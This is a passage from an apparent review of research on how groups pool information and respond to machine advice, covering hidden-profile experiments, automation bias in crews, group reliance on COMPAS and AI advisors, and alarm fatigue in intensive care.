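Shared facts can also influence a group before anyone speaks. In Gigone and Hastie's *The Common Knowledge Effect* (1993), groups of three read descriptions of students and judged their grades, first separately and then together. Facts that all three members had read influenced the group's judgment more than facts that only one had read, which is the *common-knowledge effect*. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for members' opinions before the discussion. The shared facts had mattered more because they had already shaped each member's opinion. Members were unaware of the effect, and the groups were no more accurate than the average of their members. If alerts work the same way, asking people not to dwell on an alert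 during the meeting would not remove its influence, because it would already have shaped their opinions.

Discussing the alert at length may not be harmful in itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A team that spent a long time on the alert could still decide well if the nurse also mentioned the physiotherapy.

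Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report that decision quality in the meta-analysis correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. Squaring these figures suggests that the amount pooled accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality, and the focus of discussion for about 6%.

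### Experience, money and disagreement

Most of these studies used students, but professionals have done no better. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager. In a pre-test, eight board members who saw all the information each picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among group members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose that candidate (19%). Of the 35 groups in which at least two members started with the same favourite, 29 chose that favourite. The groups were fairly confident in their decisions, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

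Twenty-one of the boards used a structured procedure, either assigning each member a candidate to represent or listing every candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Three of them chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 boards that simply talked. The procedures still made members feel they had weighed the pros and cons more carefully. All the boards worked from memory and had only 15 minutes to decide, so boards with papers in front of them might do better.

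In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers gave members identical preferences and financial incentives, but groups still chose an inferior option most of the time.

The order in which people share facts and preferences makes a larger difference. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, compared with 28% of those who did. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences and 7% when they exchanged preferences first. An AI advisor that opens a meeting with a recommendation might have the same effect as a colleague who announces a preference, although these experiments did not include an AI advisor.

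Another team that Nicholson and colleagues cite calculated that almost half of groups would still fail even if their members shared every fact, because people interpret new facts in favour of what they already prefer. For example, a doctor who has already decided that the patient is infected may hear about the physiotherapy and dismiss it.

The common-knowledge effect can also disappear when members want different things. In Myers's *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* (2018), 117 students in groups of three chose between two options. Each student had one incentive to find the correct option and another to get the option they leaned toward. Information that only one member had was no less influential than information everyone had, and a second experiment gave the same result. A safety officer and a production manager arguing over whether to shut down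 a plant may be closer to this situation than to one in which everyone wants the same outcome.

Disagreement among group members whose interests don't conflict has had mixed effects. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose members disagreed did no better than the other groups. But Myers describes an experiment on hiring an airline pilot in which groups with at least one dissenter discussed more unshared information and made better decisions.

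We can't use these experiments to estimate how often real meetings go wrong, because the researchers choose misleading shared facts. Alerts for rare events are often misleading too. In the 10,000 cases, more than five in six alerts were false, and for many of those, one group member might well have a reassuring fact that the others lack. When the alert is true and the members' own observations are worrying, giving the alert a lot of attention does little harm.

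### Following others in the laboratory

The cascade models predict that people will ignore their own information once enough others have spoken. Anderson and Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997) with two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and participants took turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting it back and publicly guessing which urn it was. They earned money for correct guesses.

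Suppose the first two people guess A, and the third draws a *b*. If the first two followed their own draws, their balls favour urn A by 4 to 1. The third person's ball counts 2 to 1 against urn A, leaving odds of 2 to 1 for it. The third person should therefore guess A despite the *b*, and so should everyone later in line. When early guesses agreed, cascades usually followed. People can evidently ignore their own information and follow others when they have good reason to.

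People follow others less often than they should when their own information points the other way. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments in which people had private information and could see what others had chosen. When the best choice was to follow others against their own information, people made the wrong choice more than half the time. On average, they went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

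This reluctance could help a group that receives a machine's answer. When seven rational people spoke in turn after seeing the answer, a first speaker whose own view differed sided with the machine at odds of only 9 to 7 in its favor. Someone who needs odds of 2 to 1 would voice their own view instead. If all seven followed the 2-to-1 rule exactly, the last speaker would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 75% in the rational group.

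Cascades can still happen under this rule. If the first speaker happens to agree with the machine, a second speaker who disagrees faces odds of 3 to 1 and gives in, as does everyone after that. The rule also protects a group only if its members have information of their own, and a manager who knows nothing about the patient has none.

### Discussion strengthens existing leanings

*Group polarization* is the tendency of discussion to push people further in the direction they already lean. It occurred in Stasser and Titus's groups in which everyone had read all the facts. Support for candidate A, the better candidate, rose from 67% before discussion to 85% after it, so polarization helped in this case. One common explanation of polarization is that people hear new arguments for the side they already favour. That can't fully explain this increase, because nobody could have learned a new fact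 about any candidate, though someone may have reminded the others of a fact they had forgotten.

Much of the older research tested whether groups take more risks than individuals, and five decades of it gave mixed results. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 effects from 33 articles and found an overall shift toward risk. It's hard to predict responses to alerts from this, because the risky choice differs from case to case. Ignoring a sepsis alert is risky, but when an alert calls for evacuating an intensive care unit, acting on it is also risky. Polarization gives a clearer prediction that discussion will strengthen whichever view most team members already held, whether they favoured acting on the alert or doubted it.

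### When groups should amplify or discount an alert

The experiments predict different reactions depending on what members know and think when the alert arrives.

| Situation | Likely reaction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group has already agreed on an estimate | Discounting | Pairs gave outside advice less weight than individuals did |
| Everyone sees the alert first, and each member has a different fact against it | Amplification | Groups failed to pool facts that only one member had |
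| Members speak in turn, and the early speakers have strong contrary information | Discounting | People gave up their own information too rarely |
| Most members already favour acting on the alert | Amplification | Discussion strengthened the majority's preference |

The same group can show both reactions. If a hospital team agrees at its evening round that a patient is recovering, it may dismiss an alert that comes an hour later. If the same alert had come before the round, it could have shaped everyone's opinion and dominated the discussion.

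An experiment could test this by showing the same alert to some teams before they discuss a case and to others after they have agreed on an estimate. Each member would hold a different fact, and the researcher would record members' private estimates at every stage. If timing matters as these studies suggest, teams that saw the alert after agreeing would give it too little weight, and teams that saw it before discussion would give it too much.

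## Experiments on crews and groups that receive machine advice

Pairs gave human advice less weight than individuals did, but facts had more influence on groups when every member had read them. A machine's output is both advice and something everyone has read, so neither finding is enough to predict how a group will treat it. Experiments with machine advice have also had mixed results, and the differences between them suggest when a group is likely to follow the machine's advice.

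### A second person at the controls

Cockpits and control rooms usually have more than one person watching the automation. Skitka's report to NASA uses its simulated flying task to test whether one person catches what the other misses. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews. As in the experiment with 80 students, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six directives that contradicted the gauges, which everyone knew to be reliable. Both crew members were responsible for spotting problems. The pilot pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

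On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a second person did not significantly change either number.

Two independent observers should have done much better. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events has a 31% chance of missing any one of them, so two such people would both miss it about 10% of the time, and two-person crews would have missed about 0.6 events. If either member could also have stopped the other from obeying a wrong directive, the crews would have followed about 1.8 wrong directives. With 48 crews of each kind, a difference that large would very probably have shown up.

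Earlier research gave reasons to expect people to be either more or less vigilant in groups. In *social facilitation*, people perform familiar tasks better when others are present. In *social loafing*, they put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Loafing might explain why the second crew member didn't help, but so might the multiplication problems or the fact that both people read the same wrong directive on the same screen. People may also leave work to a machine as they would to a colleague. In Skitka's experiment on people working alone, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

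The study also compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. The rest learned about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two kinds of error that result, and how to prevent them. These students followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 among those who learned only that they could check. Requiring students to check had no reliable effect (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen. Even the students who learned about over-reliance followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. They also missed as many unannounced events as everyone else, since there was no directive to prompt them to check the gauges.

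### Groups judging who will reoffend

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals on a task closer to a committee's work. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 233 worked in 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Each profile listed eight facts, including the defendant's age, race, current charge and earlier crimes. It also showed a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to score defendants. Participants practised on eight defendants, learned how often they and COMPAS had been right, and then judged six more without feedback. They earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Groups discussed each case in a text chat and could move on only when all members chose the same answer.

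Groups agreed with COMPAS in 73% of cases and individuals in 60%. When COMPAS was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time and individuals 53% (over-reliance). When it was right, groups rejected it 24% of the time and individuals 37% (under-reliance). Groups were correct 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which was not a significant difference.

Groups gained little because COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the defendants in the main task. In 100 such cases, groups would follow about seven more of its right predictions than individuals would, but also about six more of its wrong ones. At these rates, following COMPAS more often improves accuracy only if it is right more than about 54% of the time.

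It's also unclear whether the groups overreacted. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time, so following it in every case would have been an improvement. But the participants had no way of knowing this. In the practice round, when they could see its predictions, they were right 63.1% of the time and COMPAS was right 62.5% of the time.

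Groups sometimes overruled COMPAS, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals (4.09 versus 3.81 out of 5). COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Groups agreed with it more than individuals did, yet they were almost equally accurate for Black and white defendants (56.9% and 58.7%), while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. Other measures of fairness did not differ reliably between groups and individuals. Group members gave COMPAS more of the credit for right decisions than individuals did, but not more of the blame for wrong ones. This is evidence against the idea that groups follow algorithms to escape blame, but it is weak because participants had little to lose.

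### The machine as tiebreaker

Combining several people's votes raises agreement with the machine slightly, even if nobody influences anyone else. If three people each independently agree with it 60% of the time, their majority agrees with it in about 65% of cases (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), well below 73%.

Unlike a trio, a pair can split with no majority. If pairs settle splits by tossing a coin, their agreement with the machine stays at 60%. If they settle splits in the machine's favor, they overrule it only when both members disagree with it, and agreement rises to 84%. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the experiment's mix of pairs and trios, starting from the rates for individuals.

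| | Individuals | Trios vote, split pairs toss a coin | Trios vote, split pairs follow the machine | Actual groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with COMPAS | 60% | 63% | 74% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 54% | 65% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 34% | 23% | 24% |

Using the machine to settle ties would therefore be enough to produce roughly the pattern Chiang and colleagues found. Some groups did this in their chats. One member of a three-person group thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another said he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then agreed to whatever the others thought.

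The close fit does not prove the tiebreaker explanation, because the calculation assumes that all cases are alike and that members judge independently. The group with the car thief was also a trio, which could have voted. One of the study's results is evidence against the explanation. The researchers used participants' earlier solo judgments to identify 13 groups whose members weighed race and the seriousness of the charge in conflicting ways. Such groups should disagree more and need a tiebreaker more often, yet they agreed with COMPAS in only 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups. This difference could be chance, since the analysis was exploratory and there were only 13 such groups. Comparing pairs with trios would be a better test, because if groups use the machine as a tiebreaker, pairs should agree with it much more than trios do.

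The chat's layout may have contributed. An automated message with the COMPAS prediction always came first, and many groups began by discussing it. Individuals also saw the prediction at the start, so an early anchor can't by itself explain why groups moved further. Some group members later reposted the prediction to remind the others, a prompt that individuals didn't get.

A confident member could still persuade the group to reject the machine's prediction. In one group, someone wrote that a case "could go either way" and noted that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two gave way. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the machine's answer when everyone's opinion is weak and reject it when one person feels strongly.

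These groups differed in several ways from Minson and Mueller's pairs, who discounted human advice. The pairs had agreed on an estimate before they saw any advice, while the COMPAS groups saw the prediction before they had formed a view. The pairs estimated percentages, so they could settle on a number in between. A group that must answer yes or no can't compromise, and following the machine lets it finish without either side winning the argument. The COMPAS task was also hard enough that people working without help often disagreed. Because all members read the same eight facts, three of them knew little more than one did, so they had less reason to discount the machine. Since these conditions all changed together, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

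### Does the label "algorithm" persuade people?

Groups might also favor a machine's advice because it looks objective. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested this by giving people identical advice and changing only its label. Their three experiments had about 1,500 participants, who worked alone. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

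In the first experiment, people gave the advice about 11 percentage points more weight on easy photographs when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. On hard photographs, the increase was nearly 4 points larger. If someone guessed that a hard photograph showed 100 people and the advice was 200, the label alone would raise their final estimate by about 14 people. In the second experiment, each person received both kinds of advice, and the label had a clear effect only on hard photographs.

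The third experiment included advice that was twice the true number. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 14 points) than for the crowd (11 points), so the label did not stop them from noticing errors. The preference for the algorithm also may not have been a mistake. Software might well count heads in a crowded photograph better than people do, so the label could have given participants useful information about accuracy. For the same reason, it makes sense that they gave the algorithm extra weight on hard photographs. If the pattern carries over to groups, the difficulty of predicting reoffending would have pushed them toward COMPAS.

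Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, removed that justification by using a task that people could do perfectly without help. In four studies modelled on social conformity research, 1,445 crowd-workers sorted simple images, and a substantial share followed AI recommendations that were plainly wrong. Part of this effect was associated with the discomfort people reported about disagreeing with the AI. Liel and Zalmanson attribute this to *normative pressure*, the sense that one is supposed to go along, which differs from believing that the machine knows better. People conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life. Serious consequences might therefore make a hospital team less likely to follow wrong recommendations, unless its members worry more about blame than about the patient.

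These participants worked alone, so the studies can't show whether colleagues relieve the discomfort or add to it. Some evidence suggests that a colleague who agrees with the machine increases its influence. Smith and van Wagoner's *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams* reports four experiments with about 1,100 people who compared faces or screened job applicants. People were more likely to accept an AI's advice when a human teammate's view matched it. If the teammate had already seen the AI's answer, treating the match as further evidence would count that answer twice. People were also more likely to accept advice they had chosen to request.

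### Puzzles and quizzes

Groups sometimes resist a machine's advice better than individuals do. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 working alone and the rest in six teams of four. A simulated chatbot offered answers and explanations the researchers had written in advance. Its first nine answers were right, to build trust, and six of its last ten were wrong. Participants all answered privately before seeing the chatbot's answer. Some teams then talked before seeing it, and others afterwards.

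The teams finished with 75% to 79% of their answers right, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the chatbot. Students in teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the chatbot, but about as likely to reject its good advice. The teams' lead over the chatbot was not statistically significant, and six teams are too few to show much about teams in general.

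Part of Natali and colleagues' data casts doubt on their conclusion that discussion with peers helped more than the AI did. In the teams that talked first, discussion removed 16% of the errors that members had made separately. Seeing the chatbot's answers, with another minute to talk, then removed 41% of the errors that remained.

Experienced players used AI advice very well in a quiz tournament. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 trivia players in nine teams, which chose two AI partners for each game from a pool of 16. On bonus questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw the AI partners' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

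| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI partners, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI partner on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

When teams had no answer or weren't confident in one, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. Deferring was sensible because these teams had little information of their own to rely on.

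Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. The first figure can't be compared with the 68% over-reliance in the COMPAS experiment, because Gor and colleagues used the stricter scoring scheme, which counts only right answers that a team gave up.

When a quiz team's first answer was wrong and one AI partner gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other partner's right answer 64.5% of the time. When players relied on the AI systems' confidence scores to choose, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

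Teams could also silence an AI partner on the questions it was allowed to answer by itself. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the AI. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by silencing their partners than they would have by leaving them on. But only 9% of the decisions to silence a partner came at the best moment. Most came late, after the AI had lost the team points, and a smaller number came much too early, when the partner was still useful.

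With practice, teams' success rate at choosing between AI partners that disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They learned the right answer within minutes, but loan committees and parole boards seldom get feedback that quickly.

In logic puzzles and quizzes, unlike in predicting crime, someone who sees the right answer can often recognise it and show the others why it is right. That may be why a single well-informed member could protect these teams from a wrong answer, although no experiment has varied this feature while holding everything else constant. Being able to check is evidently not enough for a person alone, since many of Liel and Zalmanson's workers conformed even though they could see the correct answer. In a team, only one member needs to object. A sepsis alert can be only partly checked in this way, because the nurse can show the doctors that a sensor has come loose,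 but nobody on the call can prove that the patient has no infection.

### An AI member in a hidden-profile discussion

An AI system can also contribute facts. This could help with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the best answer only if its members share what each of them alone knows. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 215 students in 81 teams, who chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Each participant read only some of these points, and the points that everyone read made the best candidate look poor.

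Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which had all the facts and recommended the best candidate. The remaining teams had two people and a version of Alex that replaced the third member. It had only that member's facts, so it recommended a wrong candidate. The researchers told participants that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| Team | Chose the best candidate | Accepted Alex's recommendation |
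|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 28% | |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 29% | 41% |

Picking at random would have been right 25% of the time, so the fully informed Alex more than doubled the success rate, while the partly informed Alex made no difference.

The teams seem to have benefited from Alex's facts more than from its recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got the full list of facts from the fully informed Alex, 18 chose the best candidate, compared with one of the six that had the same Alex but didn't get the list. The teams decided for themselves whether to ask for the list, so those that asked may have been more diligent and done better for other reasons. But the results fit the older finding that groups fail at hidden profiles because members never mention the decisive facts. Teams with the fully informed Alex mentioned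 79% of the facts that only one member had, compared with 39% for teams without an AI.

The teams with the partly informed Alex questioned it more, trusted it less and rejected its candidate more than half the time. This helped them little, because at least five of the teams that rejected its candidate then chose another wrong one. All eight teams that succeeded had a member who had favoured the best candidate before the discussion. Groups that seldom over-rely on machine advice can therefore still make poor decisions if they return to what they already believed.

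Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams struggle to use an AI's information when no member can confirm it. When Alex had all the facts, someone on the team could confirm each one. But when Alex had only the missing member's facts, it had some that nobody else had, so the team couldn't confirm those. Teams were surprised by these facts and discussed them at length, but made poor use of them. If the explanation is right, groups will find an AI's information hardest to accept when it is new to them, which would be a problem for anyone designing an AI advisor. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, since the partly informed Alex also gave bad recommendations, and that alone could have lowered trust.

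An AI can influence a discussion even when the team distrusts it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle and an assistant that spoke to them during a video call. The assistant gave helpful information to some teams and misleading information to others. People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss objects that the assistant had mentioned as objects that it had not. Teams with the misleading assistant picked up its terms for minor objects even though they knew it was unhelpful and had decided not to trust it. Twenty teams are too few for fine comparisons among the four versions of the assistant that the study used. The effect on attention still matters for hidden profiles, because time spent on what a machine mentions may leave less time for something that only one member, such as a nurse, knows.

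### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared consulting a machine with consulting peers among nearly 300 managers and executives. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, and others consulted ChatGPT.

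The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

Everyone was forecasting the same company's share price, so their errors were not independent. If the share does worse than expected, the forecasts of everyone who became more optimistic get worse together, whereas the same optimism might have counted as an improvement if the share had soared. The rise in confidence is harder to explain by luck in the market, and a single month's price gave little reason for it. Peer discussion also didn't simply strengthen people's existing views, which is what group polarization would predict if most of them had started out optimistic about a share that had been rising steeply.

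The experiment doesn't show what happens when a group consults ChatGPT together, because executives consulted either their peers or ChatGPT. Adding a condition in which executives discuss ChatGPT's forecast with one another would be useful. They should end up less confident than those who consulted ChatGPT alone if peers make people more cautious whatever the source of the forecast, but they could end up even more confident if ChatGPT's optimism becomes the starting point of the discussion.

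### The age of the machines

None of these experiments used a model that was current in late 2026.

| Experiment | Machine | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Simulated flight aid | 88 of 100 events |
| Chiang and colleagues | COMPAS | 57% |
| Zercher and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Recommended the best candidate only when it had all the facts |
| Natali and colleagues | Scripted answers in the style of a chatbot | 68% |
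| Gor and colleagues | Systems built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | 30% to 80% |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | ChatGPT, in mid-2025 or earlier | One share price |

Relying on the machine would help more if the machine were more accurate. Suppose it were right 95% of the time, and people followed its right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the COMPAS experiment. Individuals would then be right about 62% of the time and groups about 74%, compared with 95% for a group that always followed the machine. The groups' greater reliance on the machine, which gained them almost nothing with COMPAS, would be a clear advantage, and their main mistake would be overruling it too often. People would probably follow a machine more if they knew it was that accurate, but in Zonca and colleagues' experiment with moving dots, participants with better artificial advisers did not increase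 their reliance enough.

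## What repeated false alarms do to people who must respond

In the quiz tournament, teams silenced AI partners that had lost them points. Intensive care nurses have used their monitors for far longer, and most of the alarms they hear need no action. *Alarm fatigue* means responding more slowly or less often to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. Part of the effect may be learning rather than tiredness. People find out how often an alarm is real and adjust how often they respond, which can be sensible if missing a real one does little harm.

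### Responding in proportion

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

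Matching is a poor policy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because responding to a random share of alarms can never beat the better of two simpler policies, responding to all of them or ignoring them all. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a random quarter of them, they make the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, where 15% of alerts are true, someone who matched would catch only about 14 of the 90 real cases that the machine flagged. If a miss counts as 20 units of loss, the total loss is about 1,800, compared with 695 for responding to every alert and 2,000 for ignoring them all.

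Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, looked more closely at individuals. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies while an alarm system inspected containers, catching 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Students could not check an alarm. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

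When alarms were unreliable, students on average seemed to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Those whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them in the second half of the experiment. But individual strategies varied. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Because the penalties for missing a true alarm and responding to a false one were equal, ignoring alarms that were mostly false was the best policy, and it left more time for ordering supplies. Hospital staff would behave the same way, but the results would be much worse where a missed emergency does much more harm than an unnecessary trip.

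People seem to tolerate many false alarms before they slow down. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues found that people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and clearly shifted to responding slowly when only 25% were.

A single cancelled threat can also weaken the response to the next one. Unlike probability matching, this *cry-wolf effect* can occur before people have had enough alarms to learn how often they are true. Breznitz studied it in experiments with electric shocks and described it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In one design, three successive warnings came before the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so their response depended heavily on whether they still believed that warning.

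### When people can check

People respond differently when they can check whether an alarm is true. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could inspect a container themselves. The check was always accurate, but it took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. When only 10% of alarms were true, students still checked almost all of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. The researchers had expected students to ignore these alarms.

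Oddly, this led students to make the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on only 87% when 90% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking. The extra checking also meant that students whose alarms were true half the time or less ordered about a fifth fewer supplies than students in the first experiment who had similarly unreliable alarms but could not check them.

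In a third experiment, nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. In a fourth, dividing students' attention with a second task brought back part of the cry-wolf effect. Three of the 12 students whose alarms were 90% false ignored more than 90% of them. Even with the second task, students still mostly checked alarms when 70% were false.

Many students accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm when 90% of alarms were true, but they would not accept a 10% risk of ignoring a real one when only 10% were true, although the points penalty was the same. They may have thought that missing a real alarm in a chemical plant would be worse regardless of the points, or they may have found it easier to justify acting than doing nothing.

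Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to act on an alarm when they can't check it and a miss would be disastrous. Airline pilots, for example, must already follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions without first judging whether the system is right.

### Trusting the silence

An alarm system also gives information when it stays silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) therefore separates *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, relaxing while it is silent. (Studies of AI advice usually use "reliance" for both.) In the 10,000 cases, an alert is right 15% of the time and silence 99.9%, so a sensible nurse would be wary of an alert and very comfortable when there is none.

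In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more real cases would then put compliance at risk, and raising it to reduce false alarms would put reliance at risk.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment in which 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. Students responded to red cues the same way whether green cues were right 95% or 75% of the time. But when a quarter of red cues were false alarms, students stopped using the green cues as well as the red ones, even though green cues were still right 90% of the time.

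Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, every student trusted the alarm's silence when it was right at least 86% of the time, no matter how many false alarms there were. It's hard to know which result applies to a hospital, because the two tasks differed in several ways. For example, Wiczorek and colleagues' students learned after every image whether the cue had been right.

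Misses can do harm too. When the students in Manzey and colleagues' study could check, they checked none of the silent cases if silence was correct 98% of the time. They checked about 40% when that accuracy fell to 93%, but only about 9% if they also had the additional task. Busy people may therefore keep relying on a system that has begun to miss things, even if they haven't decided that it deserves their trust.

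### How many hospital alarms need action

The largest count comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They stored every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care, and nurse scientists then examined the recorded signals behind 12,671 abnormal heart-rhythm alarms. The alarms totaled 2,558,760, and 88.8% of those examined were false, according to Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*.

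That average combines alarms that differ widely in how often they are true. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by a colleague of Drew's, reports that the unit had 77 beds and that the count took one month. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were true 68.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who ran to the first and glanced at the second would be responding well, although the glance might be recorded as alarm fatigue.

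Other counts seem to contradict one another. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a study of 2,942 alarms in which 86% were false, 6% were true but irrelevant and 8% mattered clinically. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a problem with a machine.

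Much of the difference may come from what researchers count. If a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds, the alarm is valid but nobody needs to do anything. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* calls such alarms nonactionable. One researcher could therefore describe a ward's alarms as mostly valid while another called the same alarms mostly useless. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite an estimate that 10% to 20% of alarms require intervention.

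Definitions of alarm fatigue vary just as much. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. It counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, of which 16 were questionnaires and only six involved observing behaviour or taking direct measurements. Nurses who report in a questionnaire that they feel worn down by alarms may still respond to every alarm that matters.

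Some failures to respond are fatal. Shah and Senapati report that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related incidents from 2009 to 2012, in which 80 patients died. These figures don't show how many of the deaths resulted from alarm fatigue. Shah and Senapati also cite a separate analysis that attributed 47.1% of heart-monitoring incidents to human errors such as flat batteries, wrongly connected leads and poor communication.

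### What nurses do when an alarm sounds

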